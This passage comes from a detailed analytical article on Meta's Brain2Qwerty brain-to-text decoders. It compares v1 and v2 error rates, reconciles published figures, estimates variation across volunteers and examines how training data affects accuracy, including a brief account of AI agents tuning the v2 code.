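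v2 doesn't receive the times of the key presses, so it can't exploit them in the same way. A longer recording would still suggest a longer sentence, but that says little about which words are in it. The larger uncertainty for v2 is the LLM. A synthetic-signal test of the complete system would show how many words it gets right through expectations alone, and it would also provide a collection of purely invented sentences to compare with the real output.

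### Whether the encoder is the limit

According to Madishetty, the v2 researchers conclude that the final error rate depends mainly on the encoder's quality. The comparison of decoders supports this. Switching from the n-gram model to the LLM gained only four points, and 39 percent of words are still wrong with the aligner and the LLM. When the encoder has lost the evidence for a word, a better language model can only improve the guess.

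The n-gram model alone improved WER by 12 points and the full system improved it by 16, so language knowledge matters a good deal even when the encoder is weak. Madishetty draws the stronger conclusion that a language model added to a weak encoder gains a "single-digit number of WER points". That is true of the LLM that received only characters, and of the LLM's advantage over the n-gram model.

For each sentence, Madishetty's muscle decoder produced a list of candidates, from which an LLM chose. The LLM got 18.5 percent of words wrong. Madishetty calculated that always choosing the best candidate would have reduced this to 9.3 percent. About half of the decoder's errors therefore came from choosing badly, although Madishetty attributes them to words that the encoder never proposed. The remaining errors reflect words missing from even the best candidate.

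The same test on v2 would show how many of its errors a better language model could remove without new recordings. The encoder is probably the main limit, but the evidence so far doesn't rule out a useful gain from a better language model.

### Half the sensors

The Decoder reports that the researchers also decoded sentences with half of the MEG sensors, and performance was nearly as good as with all of them. This is plausible because a magnetic field spreads out smoothly from its source, so neighbouring sensors pick up much of the same activity. The useful signal also comes mainly from the motor cortex, and sensors over other parts of the head add little. The result might depend on which half the researchers kept, since sensors directly above the motor cortex should matter most.

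The test is relevant to portable MEG, which the researchers see as the route to clinical use. Portable systems use sensors that work at room temperature, so they need no tank of liquid helium and can sit against the scalp and move with the head. They often have fewer sensors than a conventional scanner, and the v2 result suggests that this difference alone would reduce accuracy only slightly. But leaving out half the sensors of a large scanner doesn't reproduce the other differences. Portable sensors have their own level of noise, and they pick up extra interference when they move through any magnetic field left in the room. They also get a stronger signal because they sit closer to the brain, which could offset some of the noise and interference.

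### Tuning by AI agents

Three independent AI agents, all based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, worked on v2's code. According to The Decoder, they found several techniques that helped for all nine volunteers, and they beat a standard optimisation method by a clear margin.

One of these techniques was label smoothing. Ordinary training pushes a model to give the correct answer a probability of 100 percent. Label smoothing lowers that target, perhaps to 90 percent, and spreads the rest over the other possible answers. This discourages the model from assigning very high probabilities to answers that a noisy recording doesn't support.

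The agents also found modality dropout, which randomly hides one of the model's types of input during training. In v2, this could be either the characters or the word embeddings. An LLM is already trained on text, so it might otherwise rely on the characters and make no use of the unfamiliar embeddings. Hiding the characters some of the time forces it to learn to use the embeddings too. The embeddings seem to contribute about ten points, so modality dropout could plausibly produce a real improvement.

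The third technique was to shorten the prompts, the text given to the LLM along with the brain data. A shorter prompt gives the LLM less irrelevant text to process, though it is less clear why this should improve accuracy.

All three changes are modest and familiar to machine-learning engineers. A conventional search usually tries different values for settings that a person chose in advance, while an agent that can edit the code can add a technique that the person didn't include. The gains held for every volunteer, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely found settings that suited one person's data. The Decoder doesn't say how large the margin was, so it's unclear how many points of v2's accuracy the agents contributed.

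The agents did badly when the researchers gave them a more open-ended task. They made extensive changes to the code, and most of the resulting computing jobs crashed. The researchers concluded that human research remains essential for now. They based this conclusion on a single model, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones.

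## Comparison with the first Brain2Qwerty

The headline accuracy of the first Brain2Qwerty was up to 80 percent of characters, and that of the second was up to 78 percent of words, which are much harder to get right. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the system got worse. The two experiments also differed in language, sentence variety, hours of recording per person and whether the decoder was given the timing of each keystroke.

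### The v1 experiment

Lévy and colleagues recruited 35 healthy volunteers in San Sebastián, all right-handed native Spanish speakers. To qualify, volunteers had to type with at least 80 percent accuracy on a keyboard hidden under a cardboard box. The researchers recorded 20 people with MEG and 20 with EEG, including five who did both, for a little under an hour each. They excluded one MEG volunteer because of metal interference, which left 19.

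Dolan (2026), in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, reports that the MEG data contained 5,100 typed sentences of five to eight words. These were repetitions of only 128 different sentences. Each volunteer typed each one about twice, so there were about 40 recordings of every sentence.

To keep v1 from memorising whole sentences, the researchers divided the 128 sentences, not just the recordings, into 80 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing. They also kept similar sentences in the same set. This left only about 13 sentences for testing, so v1's average error rate could depend noticeably on which 13 they were.

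For each key press, v1 received the signal from 0.2 seconds before the press to 0.3 seconds after it. A convolutional network, with one layer adapted to each volunteer, condensed this window into a list of 2,048 numbers. A transformer then compared all the windows in the sentence and gave each window a probability for each of 29 classes: the 26 letters, the space, digits and everything else. Because v1 received one window per key press, its input always showed how many characters the sentence had.

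The n-gram model, which the researchers had trained on the Spanish Wikipedia, then chose the characters with the best combined score:

score = log P(character | brain signal) + α × log P(character | preceding characters)

The researchers set the weight α to 5, so the n-gram language model could override the network's prediction unless the network gave it a fairly high probability. On correctly typed characters, the convolutional network alone had an error rate of 52 percent, and adding the transformer reduced it to 38 percent. The n-gram model lowered the overall error rate further.

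The n-gram model could also introduce errors into v1's output when the signal was weak. In one EEG example, the target was "la presencia de los tipos impone los retos" (the presence of the types imposes the challenges), and the output was "la declarada de los celos eran a los actos". Every output word is real Spanish, but the sentence is ungrammatical and meaningless.

### Two sets of published results

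In the February 2025 preprint, v1 had an average character error rate of 32 percent with MEG and 67 percent with EEG. The journal version, *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity* (Levy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives 29 and 65 percent. Both versions describe the same 35 volunteers, so the newer figures replace the older ones and don't come from a second experiment.

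The exclusion of one MEG volunteer can't explain the three-point improvement. The preprint also mentions the exclusion. Even if its average had included that person, their error rate would have had to be 89 percent (20 × 32 − 19 × 29) to raise the average from 29 percent across 19 people to 32 percent across 20. The preprint's worst MEG result was 45 percent.

Brain2Qwerty's character error rate with MEG fell from 32 percent in the preprint to 29 percent in the journal version, more likely because the researchers changed how they trained the model than because the test became easier. i-SCOOP gives a training time of about 18 hours, against 12 in the preprint, on a graphics card with the same type of chip. EEGNet, a small neural network that researchers often use as a baseline for brain-computer interfaces, had an error rate 2.25 times Brain2Qwerty's in the preprint and 2.5 times in the journal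 version, or about 72 percent both times. An easier test would probably have lowered EEGNet's error rate too.

The journal version of the v1 paper appeared on 29 June 2026, the day Meta announced v2. Meta released the code for v1 and v2 at the same time. This timing probably explains why several articles about v2 contain v1's results. For example, i-SCOOP describes v1's network and its 29 percent character error rate under a headline about v2.

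### Converting v1's accuracy into words

The 80 percent figure is the share of characters decoded correctly for v1's best MEG volunteers, whose character error rate was 19 percent in the preprint and 18 percent in the journal version. The Decoder's *Meta AI reconstructs typed sentences from brain activity with 80% accuracy* omits "up to" and the unit from its headline but includes both in the text. A fair comparison with v2 needs the same unit for both systems.

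v2's large improvement over v1 is in word accuracy. Its average character error rate is slightly worse, at 31 percent compared with 29 percent for v1. Tests of v2's components showed that its LLM raises the character error rate. v2's encoder with an n-gram model reaches 26 percent, which is still only three points better than v1.

Lévy and colleagues scored v1 by character and by typing hand (whether the decoded key was on the correct side of the keyboard), but not by word. The Next Web says that v1 "topped out around 48 per cent" in word accuracy, but gives no source. The same article wrongly says that v2 needs the time of each key press, so its figure for v1 may also be unreliable.

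v1's word error rate can be estimated from its character error rate. The closest system with both rates is v2's encoder with an n-gram model, which gets 26 percent of characters and 43 percent of words wrong. Its word error rate is therefore 1.65 times its character error rate. At the same ratio, v1's 29 percent of wrong characters would mean 48 percent of wrong words.

But v1's Spanish words averaged 6.4 characters including the space, compared with 4.7 in v2's sentence "cars are not allowed on this road", and a longer word has more chances to contain an error. If a wrong word contains the same number of wrong characters in both languages, the estimate rises to 48 × 6.4 / 4.7, or 65 percent. v1's average word error rate was probably between 48 and 65 percent. The Next Web's figure, which corresponds to a word error rate of 52 percent, falls inside that range if it describes the average volunteer.

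The same conversion gives v1's best volunteer a word accuracy of roughly 59 to 70 percent. The best v2 volunteer reached 78 percent, so the apparent drop from 80 to 78 percent is probably a gain of 8 to 19 points.

InfoQ reports that v2's word error rate is "nearly twice as good" as v1's. Since v2's rate is 39 percent, v1's would have to be above 70 percent. The estimates above suggest that v1 made 1.2 to 1.7 times as many word errors as v2, and The Next Web's figure gives 1.3. InfoQ's description is probably too generous, though it could be right if v1 made fewer letter errors per incorrect word than v2.

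### What changed between the studies

| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 35 (20 with MEG, 20 with EEG, five with both) | 9, all with MEG |
| Language | Spanish | English |
| How volunteers received each sentence | Read it | Heard it |
| Sentences typed during MEG | About 5,100 | About 22,000 |
| Sentence variety | 128 different sentences | Far more varied |
| MEG recording per person | Just under 1 hour | 10 hours |
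| MEG recording in total | About 20 hours | About 90 hours |
| Keystroke timing | Supplied to the decoder | Not supplied |
| Encoder | Convolutional network and transformer | Convolutional network and Conformer |
| Language model | Character n-gram model | Aligner and fine-tuned LLM |
| Average character error rate with MEG | 29% | 31% |
| Average word error rate with MEG | Roughly 48–65% (estimate) | 39% |

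All of these differences affect any comparison of v1's published error rates with v2's. Some favour v1, because its decoder was given the time of each key press and its volunteers typed sentences of fairly uniform length and style. Others favour v2, above all the ten hours of recording per person. The effect of the language is hard to predict, because English words are shorter but Spanish spelling is more regular, which makes the next letter easier to guess.

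The comparison on v2's own recordings avoids this problem. V1's n-gram method got 43 percent of words wrong, and the full v2 got 39 percent wrong. Both systems used v2's encoder, so the comparison measures the effect of the new language stages but not how much the encoder improved. To measure that, the researchers could train v1's encoder on v2's recordings, with the key-press times, and compare its character error rate with the 28 percent of v2's encoder.

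### Whether typing rhythm explains v1's accuracy

The key-press times raised a more basic doubt about whether v1's accuracy came from the brain recordings at all. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, a 2026 paper from the University of Oxford, found that timing accounted for most of the success of a related system. That system, which d'Ascoli and colleagues published in 2025, identifies the words a person is hearing. It cuts a three-second window from the MEG recording at the start of each word and processes all the windows of a sentence together.

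Most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring windows contain much of the same signal. If the second word starts d readings after the first, then

first window at position n + d = second window at position n

A network can work out the time between the two words by finding the shift that makes their windows match. "The" takes much less time to say than a long word, so this interval alone narrows down the possible words. The Oxford researchers replaced the MEG data with artificial pulses unrelated to the speech, but they cut the windows at the same moments. The decoder identified 22.0 percent of words correctly from the artificial signal and 22.3 percent from the real one. When they generated a separate artificial signal for each window, which removed the overlap, accuracy fell to 5.8 percent.

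v1 was open to the same suspicion, since it also processed overlapping windows together and some of its authors had worked on the word decoder. But the same control gave a very different result for v1, whose balanced character accuracy fell from 34.9 percent to 6.8 percent, not far above the 3.45 percent expected by chance. The results on the validation sentences were almost the same, at 37.0 and 6.5 percent.

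Timing should matter less in typing than in speech. The volunteers typed 152 characters a minute, or one about every 0.4 seconds, so half-second windows overlapped by a fifth on average, whereas neighbouring windows in the speech data shared 91 percent of their readings. The interval between two key presses is also a weaker clue to a letter than a word's duration is to the word.

v1's character error rate of 29 percent implies that it got about 71 percent of characters right. The balanced accuracy of 34.9 percent is lower because it gives rare letters as much weight as common ones. In the preprint, v1 decoded "z", "k" and "w" no better than chance. Each of these letters makes up less than 0.1 percent of the text, so they hardly affect the character error rate, but each one lowers the balanced accuracy.

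The experiment rules out typing rhythm as the main source of v1's accuracy. It doesn't prove that the rest came from the brain, because the artificial signals removed everything in the recording, including any traces of eye or muscle movement. Among other precautions against such traces, the v1 study used a small square in the middle of the screen that turned ten degrees with each key press, so that volunteers would keep their eyes still instead of moving them as if reading. The difference between left-hand and right-hand key presses also had the pattern across the sensors that motor activity typically produces.

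The 6.8 percent also doesn't measure how much the key-press times helped v1 when it had the brain signal as well. The rhythm of a sentence alone reveals little about its letters, but the brain signal is much easier to interpret when the model knows which half-second belongs to which letter. v2 can also skip or add letters, which v1 couldn't. v2 therefore reached roughly the same character error rate on a harder task.

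### How much of the gain came from more data

In a post quoted by InfoQ, Tory Green, a co-founder of the computing company io.net, argued that v2's lead over v1 comes "almost entirely" from having ten times as much training data, not from a better design. That tenfold increase is per person. Because v2 had fewer volunteers, it had only about four times as many sentences and hours of MEG as v1 in total.

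The best evidence for Green's view comes from training v2's encoder on different amounts of data. According to *Text Without Typing*, its character error rate was roughly 50 percent with 20 hours of recordings and roughly 25 percent with 90. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as log-linear, which means that each doubling of the data brings about the same gain. A line through the two points is

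character error rate ≈ 50 − 11.5 × log₂(hours / 20)

so each doubling removes about 11.5 points.

v1 had about 20 hours of MEG in total, which allows a rough comparison at equal amounts of data. Before its n-gram correction, v1 got about 39 percent of characters wrong (38 percent of the correctly typed ones and 65 percent of the few mistyped ones). v2's encoder, with the same number of hours, got about 50 percent wrong. By the formula, it would need about 39 hours to match v1.

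With only as much data as v1 had, v2's encoder would have been worse than v1's, presumably because it had to find the letters without keystroke timing and in more varied sentences. With the extra recordings, it did much better than v1. The new language stages helped less, lowering the word error rate by four points. This fits the view, which Madishetty attributes to the v2 researchers, that the encoder matters most.

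Green is therefore probably right that data contributed more to v2's accuracy than the new language model did. Green's "almost entirely" is harder to defend, because the curve shows how v2's design improves with more data, and v1's design might have improved less. v1's error rate did fall with more recordings, but the researchers could test this only up to the 20 hours they had. The new design also removed the need for key-press times, which more data alone could not have done for v1.

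The v2 volunteers typed more varied sentences as well as more of them. v1 learned from only about 100 different sentences, each recorded about 40 times. Before the n-gram correction, its character error rate was 68 percent on words missing from those sentences, far above its average. Lévy and colleagues point out that the missing words tended to be rare, and rare words may be harder for other reasons. Still, a decoder trained on a letter in only a few dozen words has little chance to learn how the finger movement changes with the surrounding letters. Ten hours of the same 128 sentences would probably have helped v1 much less than ten hours of new ones.

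## How far participants differ, and what nine people can show

The researchers recorded fewer people for v2 than for v1 but spent ten times as long with each. They could therefore measure each v2 volunteer's error rate quite precisely, but nine people give only a rough idea of how well the system would work for others like them.

### The spread in the first experiment

In the v1 experiment, character error rates varied widely between volunteers with MEG and much less with EEG. The table gives the rates from the preprint by Lévy and colleagues and from the journal version by Levy and colleagues.

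| | Best volunteer | Average | Worst volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG, preprint | 19% | 32% | 45% |
| MEG, journal version | 18% | 29% | 47% |
| EEG, preprint | 61% | 67% | 71% |

At the MEG error rates in the journal version, a 31-character sentence such as "el beneficio supera los riesgos" would have about six wrong characters for the best volunteer and about 15 for the worst. Even the worst MEG volunteer had a much lower error rate than the best EEG volunteer, so in this experiment the recording method affected accuracy more than differences between volunteers did.

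The MEG volunteers' average error rate fell by three points between the preprint and the journal version, but the volunteers didn't move closer together. The lowest error rate fell by only one point, and the highest rose by two. The 17 people in between must therefore have improved by about three and a half points on average.

People also differed on the simplest test, in which a linear classifier told left-hand from right-hand key presses. The standard deviation, a measure of how far individuals typically lie from the average, was about six percentage points for MEG and four for EEG. (These values come from multiplying the preprint's standard errors by the square root of the number of volunteers.)

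The preprint's error margins for the full system need a correction. It gives the average character error rate as 32 ± 0.6 percent for MEG and 67 ± 1.5 percent for EEG, where the margin is the standard error of the mean:

standard error = standard deviation / √(number of volunteers)

Neither margin is possible. One of the 19 MEG volunteers had an error rate of 19 percent and another had 45 percent, so the standard error would be 1.0 percentage points even if the other 17 all had the average error rate. The EEG error rates ranged from 61 to 71 percent, so their standard error can be at most about 1.1 points.

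The standard errors for MEG and EEG were almost certainly swapped. If the standard error for MEG is 1.5, the standard deviation is 6.5 points, and 19 people drawn from a bell curve with that standard deviation would typically span 24 points. The observed span was 26. If the standard error for EEG is 0.6, the typical span is 10 points, which matches the observed span exactly.

### The nine v2 volunteers

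Published accounts of v2 give much less detail about individuals. The abstract, Meta's announcement and The Decoder report the average and some results for the best volunteer, but not the other eight error rates. The Decoder lists "significant differences between participants" among the study's open questions.

The eight volunteers other than the best had an average error rate of 41 percent, so the worst volunteer's rate must be at least that high. The invented sentence about falling down the stairs came from the worst volunteer, but it is weak evidence of that person's average because it is only one sentence and was probably chosen because it was so wrong.

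There is no sign that ten times more data per person made participants' error rates more alike. The best of the nine v2 volunteers had an error rate 44 percent below the group's average, while the best of the 19 v1 volunteers was 38 percent below. If the underlying spread were the same, we would expect the larger gap in v1, because the best of 19 people usually stands out more than the best of nine.

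This comparison is less certain because the unit changed from characters to words. For a decoder that works letter by letter, measuring errors by word usually makes people look more alike, because a poor decoder's word error rate levels off as it nears 100 percent. But v2's LLM may have the opposite effect if it corrects the sentences of people with strong signals and generates false ones for people with weak signals. The extra data clearly helped the group, but the relative differences between people may be about as large as before.

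### The median of 47.8 percent

*Text Without Typing* reports a median word error rate of 47.8 percent across the nine volunteers when the researchers trained the system on everyone's recordings, and 66.5 percent when they trained it on one person's alone. A median of 47.8 percent fits the finished system's average of 39 percent only if error rates differed sharply between participants.

Such a division is unlikely. If the nine error rates roughly followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 11 points, the median would usually fall within three points of the average.

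The article doesn't say which version of the system produced the 47.8 percent. The table compares that figure with the average word error rate of each version the researchers tested.

| Version | Average word error rate | Position of the 47.8% median |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 7 points below the average |
| LLM with the encoder's characters only | About 49% | 1 point below |
| Encoder and n-gram model | 43% | 5 points above |
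| Full v2 | 39% | 9 points above |

The LLM that received only characters fits best, but the encoder alone is also plausible. Pooled training matters most for the encoder, which has to learn what each person's signals look like. A few volunteers with very high error rates could also have raised the encoder's average well above its median.

The researchers may also have used a simpler setup for this comparison than for the final result. The finished v2 averages the LLM adapters of nine people, but a system trained on one person has only one. To isolate the effect of pooling the recordings, they would have had to keep the rest of the system the same.

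The 47.8 percent is therefore best read as a result from a comparison of training methods, not as the finished system's median. If it did describe the finished system, the typical participant's word accuracy would be only 52 percent, and the 61 percent average would depend heavily on four unusually good participants.

### What the best of nine implies

The average and the best result are enough for a rough estimate of the whole spread. Suppose that word error rates in the population follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. The best of nine randomly chosen people then falls, on average, 1.49 standard deviations below the mean. The gap in v2 is 17 points, so

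standard deviation ≈ (39 − 22) / 1.49 ≈ 11.4 points

Because the curve is symmetrical, the worst of the nine would be about as far above the average as the best is below it, at 56 percent. A 95 percent confidence interval for the population average would be

39 ± 2.31 × 11.4 / √9 = 39 ± 8.8

or about 30 to 48 percent. The multiplier 2.31 comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the difficulty of estimating a standard deviation from only nine people.

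These numbers are an illustration, not results of the study. The method can be tested on v1, where the best and worst results are both known. For 19 people, the best and worst should each lie 1.84 standard deviations from the mean. With the preprint's average and best result, the method predicts a worst error rate of 45 percent, which is correct. With the journal version's figures, it predicts 40 percent, but the real value was 47. The estimate of 56 percent for v2's worst volunteer could easily be wrong by 7 points too.

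A single extreme value also gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. In about two-thirds of groups of nine, the best person is between 1.0 and 2.0 standard deviations from the group's average, so the standard deviation in v2 could plausibly be from 9 to 17 points. At 17 points, the interval for the average would run from 26 to 52 percent.

The uncertainty has a lower limit that doesn't depend on these guesses. Even if the eight other volunteers all had the same error rate, about 41 percent, the best volunteer's result would put the standard deviation at 6.4 points, and the usual formula would give an interval of 34 to 44 percent. So the average for people like these volunteers is uncertain by at least five points in either direction, and probably by nine.

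A prospective user would care more about the range for one new person, which is wider still. With a standard deviation of 11.4 points, a tenth volunteer who also spent ten hours in the scanner would have a 95 percent prediction interval of

39 ± 2.31 × 11.4 × √(1 + 1/9) = 39 ± 27.8

or about 11 to 67 percent. At one end of that range, most sentences would need little or no correction. At the other, two words in three would be wrong.

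A tenth volunteer recruited in the same way as the first nine would have a one in ten chance of doing better than all of them, because each of the ten is equally likely to be the best. This doesn't require assuming that error rates follow a bell curve. The 22 percent error rate is a real result for one person, but most new volunteers should expect a higher one.

With the same system and the same standard deviation, the expected best word error rate would be 29 percent in a group of three and 13 percent in a group of fifty. A headline based on the best volunteer could therefore rise from "up to 71 percent" to "up to 87 percent" accuracy just because more people were tested.

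Nine people are too few to show how often the system would fail completely. If one person in ten produced signals that v2 could hardly decode, a random group of nine would include no such person 39 percent of the time.

### Differences between people, sentences and days

Some of the variation between volunteers could be due to chance, since some may have had easier test sentences or a better day in the scanner.

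The v1 preprint reports standard errors of 1.1 and 1.2 points for the best and worst MEG volunteers, calculated across their sentences. If all 19 volunteers were equally easy to decode, standard errors of that size would produce a gap of about four points between the best and the worst. The actual gap was 26 points, so nearly all of it reflects something other than the choice of sentences.

The EEG volunteers, by contrast, may have differed very little in how well the system could decode them, probably because it recovered so little from any of them. The standard errors for the best and worst volunteers were 2.0 and 2.3 points. Errors of that size are enough to produce a gap of about eight points between the best and worst of 20 equally decodable people, and the actual gap was ten.

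Lévy and colleagues also looked at individual sentences from their best, median and worst MEG volunteers. Because a single test set was small, they trained several models, each with a different split of the sentences, and combined the test results. This gave them a wider range of sentences for each person, and the repeated recordings let them see how much the error rate varied when someone retyped a sentence.

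For v2, testing on a limited number of sentences should add little uncertainty. If the researchers tested on a tenth of the best volunteer's 2,400 sentences, the 22 percent figure is probably accurate to within two or three points for that person. Having each volunteer type more test sentences would therefore barely improve 39 percent as an estimate for people in general, and recruiting more people would help far more. With 36 volunteers instead of nine, the illustrative margin would shrink from 8.8 points to about four, but at ten hours each the recordings would take 360 hours.

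Differences between days are harder to rule out. The v1 researchers recorded each volunteer for less than an hour per scanner, so a person with one unusually noisy recording would look the same as a person whose brain signals are always hard to decode. The ten hours of recording in v2 must have taken several visits, which should average out some of the variation between days.

Madishetty's work on facial muscles gives an idea of how much results can vary within one person. All the recordings came from a single speaker, with the validation and test sentences taken from different parts. The same decoder got 35.5 percent of words wrong on the validation sentences and 26.1 percent on the test sentences. Madishetty had tuned the decoder on the validation sentences, which should have lowered its error rate on them, so the real difference may be larger.

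That nine-point gap is nearly as large as the standard deviation between v2 participants estimated above. It may come from easier sentences as well as changes in the signal, and muscle recordings have their own sources of noise. Still, it shows that results from one part of a person's recordings may not carry over to another part.

If the Brain2Qwerty v2 researchers drew their test sentences from every visit, the training set contained other sentences from the same visits, recorded with much the same head position and background noise. A volunteer who came back on a new day might then have a higher error rate than the published one. A stricter test would use sentences from a visit whose recordings were all kept out of training.

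### Who the volunteers were

A confidence interval applies only to people who resemble the volunteers. The v1 group was fairly uniform. Dolan describes them as skilled touch typists with an average age of about 32, and 77 percent were women. None reported a history of neurological or psychiatric disorders. In the screening test, they heard words and typed them with the keyboard covered.

This selection probably lowered the error rates. The v1 decoder did much worse on mistyped characters, and the screening kept out people who make many typing mistakes. The researchers also removed every sentence with more than ten typing errors, although this affected fewer than 5 percent of sentences.

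Much less is known about the v2 volunteers, who were healthy and typed in English. The Next Web, citing Gizmodo, says they were recorded in San Sebastián, where the researchers had recorded the v1 volunteers. The article wrongly attributes several v1 details to v2, so the location may be another such mistake. If it is correct, some of the nine may have typed in a second language, which could have made them slower or less regular than native speakers.

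The ten hours of recording also narrow the group, because people who agree to spend that long in a scanner and complete every visit are likely to be patient and good at keeping still. Researchers planning such long recordings have a reason to choose people whose first session gives a clean signal. Neither the abstract nor Meta's announcement describes how the researchers chose the nine participants. If they chose people this way, 39 percent would be too optimistic even for healthy typists.

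Lévy and colleagues suggest that a system trained on typing might suit people with neurodegenerative diseases who can still move their hands, but not people with locked-in syndrome, who can't type at all. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* goes further and says there is currently no clear path to using typing-based decoding for anyone who can't move their fingers. Recruiting more healthy typists would make the 39 percent average more precise, but it wouldn't show what error rate these patients could expect.

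## What explains the differences between individuals

All nine v2 volunteers spent ten hours in the scanner, so recording time alone can't explain why the best one had roughly half the error rate of the others. The researchers compared training on one person's recordings with training on everyone's, and they also varied the total amount of training data. Both experiments show what improves the decoder for the group. The evidence about why it works better for one person than for another is weaker and consists mostly of correlations from v1.

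### Training on one person or on everyone

*Text Without Typing* reports that training on all participants' recordings, rather than one person's, lowered the median word error rate from 66.5 percent to 47.8 percent.

The evidence is mixed on whether training a decoder on other people's recordings makes it more accurate. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025), a study of eight people listening to stories, found that a decoder trained on several people was no more accurate than one trained on a single person. But *Cross-subject decoding of human neural data for speech Brain Computer Interfaces* found that a decoder trained jointly on the two largest sets of speech recordings from electrodes implanted in the cortex matched or beat decoders trained on one participant.

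One possible reason is that typing and speaking are movements. The hand area of the motor cortex is in about the same place in everyone, and skilled typists usually press a given key with the same finger. The brain's response to the meaning of a story may vary more from person to person. This explanation is a guess, because the studies also differed in recording method and in hours of recording per person.

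Some of the gain in v2 may come from the extra text in pooled training rather than the extra brain recordings. Pooling exposes the system to about nine times as many English sentences, so it can learn more about which letters and words go together. To separate the two effects, the researchers could train a model on one person's recordings while giving its language stages the text that all nine people typed.

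The medians don't show who gained most from pooling, because the median of nine people is the fifth-best result, and a different person may be fifth under each training method. People with weak signals might gain most, because their own recordings are too noisy to learn from alone. Pooling would then reduce the differences in accuracy between volunteers. Or the gains might go mainly to people whose signals resemble the group's, which would leave someone with an unusual brain or typing style further behind. Comparing each volunteer's error rates under the two methods would show which is right.

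### How the model adjusts to each person

v1 was also trained on everyone together, but its convolutional network had one layer with separate weights for each volunteer. At each moment, this layer takes a list of signals x derived from the sensors and multiplies it by a matrix M that belongs to person p:

y = Mₚ x

Suppose the signal for a right-hand key press is strongest at one sensor for one volunteer and three centimetres away for another. Each volunteer's matrix can move that signal to the same position in y, so the rest of the network, which everyone shares, can treat the two signals alike. A matrix can also amplify a weak signal, but it amplifies the noise too, and it can't recover activity that the sensors never picked up.

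Lévy and colleagues didn't test v1 without this layer, so its contribution is unknown. They do mention that the lack of such a layer may have limited the performance of EEGNet, the small network they used as a baseline.

The joint implant decoder makes a similar adjustment, using a matrix and an added constant for each dataset and each day of recording. For a new participant, it needs only a new adjustment or a brief period of further training, so a linear formula must be able to correct much of the difference between two people with implants. If the same were true of MEG, a tenth volunteer might need far less than ten hours in the scanner, but v2's published results cover only the nine people who supplied its training data.

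In v2, the LLM's adaptation to each person mostly disappears when the researchers average the nine adapters, so any strong adjustment to the individual would have to come from the encoder or the aligner. *MEG-XL* (2026) instead proposes giving the decoder a much longer stretch of the recording than the word or syllable it is decoding. The paper argues that patterns specific to a person run through the whole recording, and that a decoder given only a short window can't use them.

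### What more recordings would do

Under the log-linear trend that Zhang and colleagues found, each doubling of the recordings takes about 11.5 points off the encoder's character error rate.

| Hours of recordings | Hours added | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | | 50% |
| 40 | 20 | 38.5% |
| 80 | 40 | 27% |
| 160 (projected) | 80 | 15.5% |

Each equal reduction in errors takes twice as many hours as the one before. The researchers saw no plateau by 90 hours, but the trend can't continue forever because it would reach zero errors at about 400 hours. It is also based on two rounded figures, for 20 and 90 hours. If the endpoint is The Decoder's figure of 28 percent for the finished encoder, each doubling of the hours removes about 10 percentage points.

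This curve describes the pooled data, and its 20-hour point is already more than any one person supplied. The researchers could have reached 20 hours by taking everything from two people or a little over two hours from each of the nine, and these choices would test different things. In v1, Lévy and colleagues retrained the model on random subsets of the training data, which cut everyone's share by about the same proportion. Error rates fell steadily as the subsets grew (R = 0.93), but this result also describes the group as a whole.

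A prospective user would want to see how each person's error rate changed with hours of recording. More scanning might help the worst volunteer if their error rate was still falling at ten hours, but if it had levelled off at five, something other than the amount of data would be limiting accuracy. The best evidence that recording one person for more than ten hours remains useful comes from *LibriBrain*, a dataset of more than 50 hours of MEG from a single volunteer listening to Sherlock Holmes stories. More training data substantially improved decoding, although the tasks, such as detecting speech and classifying its sounds, were simpler than writing out sentences.

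The v2 results also suggest that an hour of a person's own recordings improves accuracy for that person more than an hour of someone else's. Extending the pooled curve down to ten hours gives a character error rate of about 61 percent, at which very few words would be correct. But the median single-person model, trained on at most ten hours, got about a third of words right. The comparison is rough, because the curve's slope may change below 20 hours and the two results may come from different versions of the system.

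People who spend equal time in the scanner can also produce different amounts of text, since faster typists complete more sentences. Typing 20 percent more than average would provide about a quarter of a doubling in data (log₂ 1.2 = 0.26). If a person's own data followed the pooled curve, that would lower their character error rate by three percentage points. Differences of this size could explain some of the variation between volunteers, but hardly the gap between a word error rate of 22 percent and the average of 41 percent.

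In v1, recording time did vary. The Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language notes that three of the 19 MEG volunteers appear in the data under more than one participant number, two of them twice and one three times, which makes 23 sets of recordings. The preprint's average of 0.93 hours "per participant" must refer to these sets, because 23 × 0.93 is 21.4 hours, close to the reported total of 21.5. So most volunteers typed for just under an hour, but two had nearly two hours of recordings and one had nearly three. *From Thought to Action* (2025), a companion study of the same recordings, reports two to six sessions per person, which is consistent with this variation.

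Some of the variation between participants in v1 might therefore come from unequal amounts of data. Because the recordings are public, anyone could check whether these three people had unusually low error rates, or retrain the model with only one set from each of them.

### Finger movements and typing mistakes

Brain2Qwerty v1 tended to confuse neighbouring keys. Lévy and colleagues found a linear correlation of 0.73 between the distance separating two keys and how often v1 mistook one for the other. Squaring this gives 0.53, so distance accounts for about half the variation in these errors.

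The researchers also used a standard clustering algorithm to group the network's internal representations of key presses, without giving it any information about the keyboard. With two groups, it separated the left-hand keys from the right-hand keys perfectly. With up to ten, the groups still followed the keyboard's layout. The network had evidently learned to distinguish finger movements, even though its training data labeled key presses only by letter.

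These analyses combine data from all the MEG volunteers, so they don't show why one person is easier to decode than another, but they do make some explanations more likely. If v1 relies on movement signals, the strength and consistency of those signals should affect a person's error rate more than factors such as vocabulary.

Typing mistakes provide a second clue. v1's error rate was 65 percent for mistyped characters and 38 percent for correctly typed ones. The surrounding letters might contribute to this gap, so Lévy and colleagues repeated the comparison with only the convolutional network, which processes one key press at a time. The error rate was still higher for mistyped characters, at 71 percent against 52. They concluded that decoding is less accurate when the typist executes a movement inaccurately.

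The scoring method may also explain part of the gap. Lévy and colleagues generally compared v1's output with the letter the volunteer should have typed. If someone meant "n" but hit "m", a decoder that detected the movement towards "m" would still be marked wrong. Scoring the same output against the keys people actually pressed would show how much of the gap the scoring method explains.

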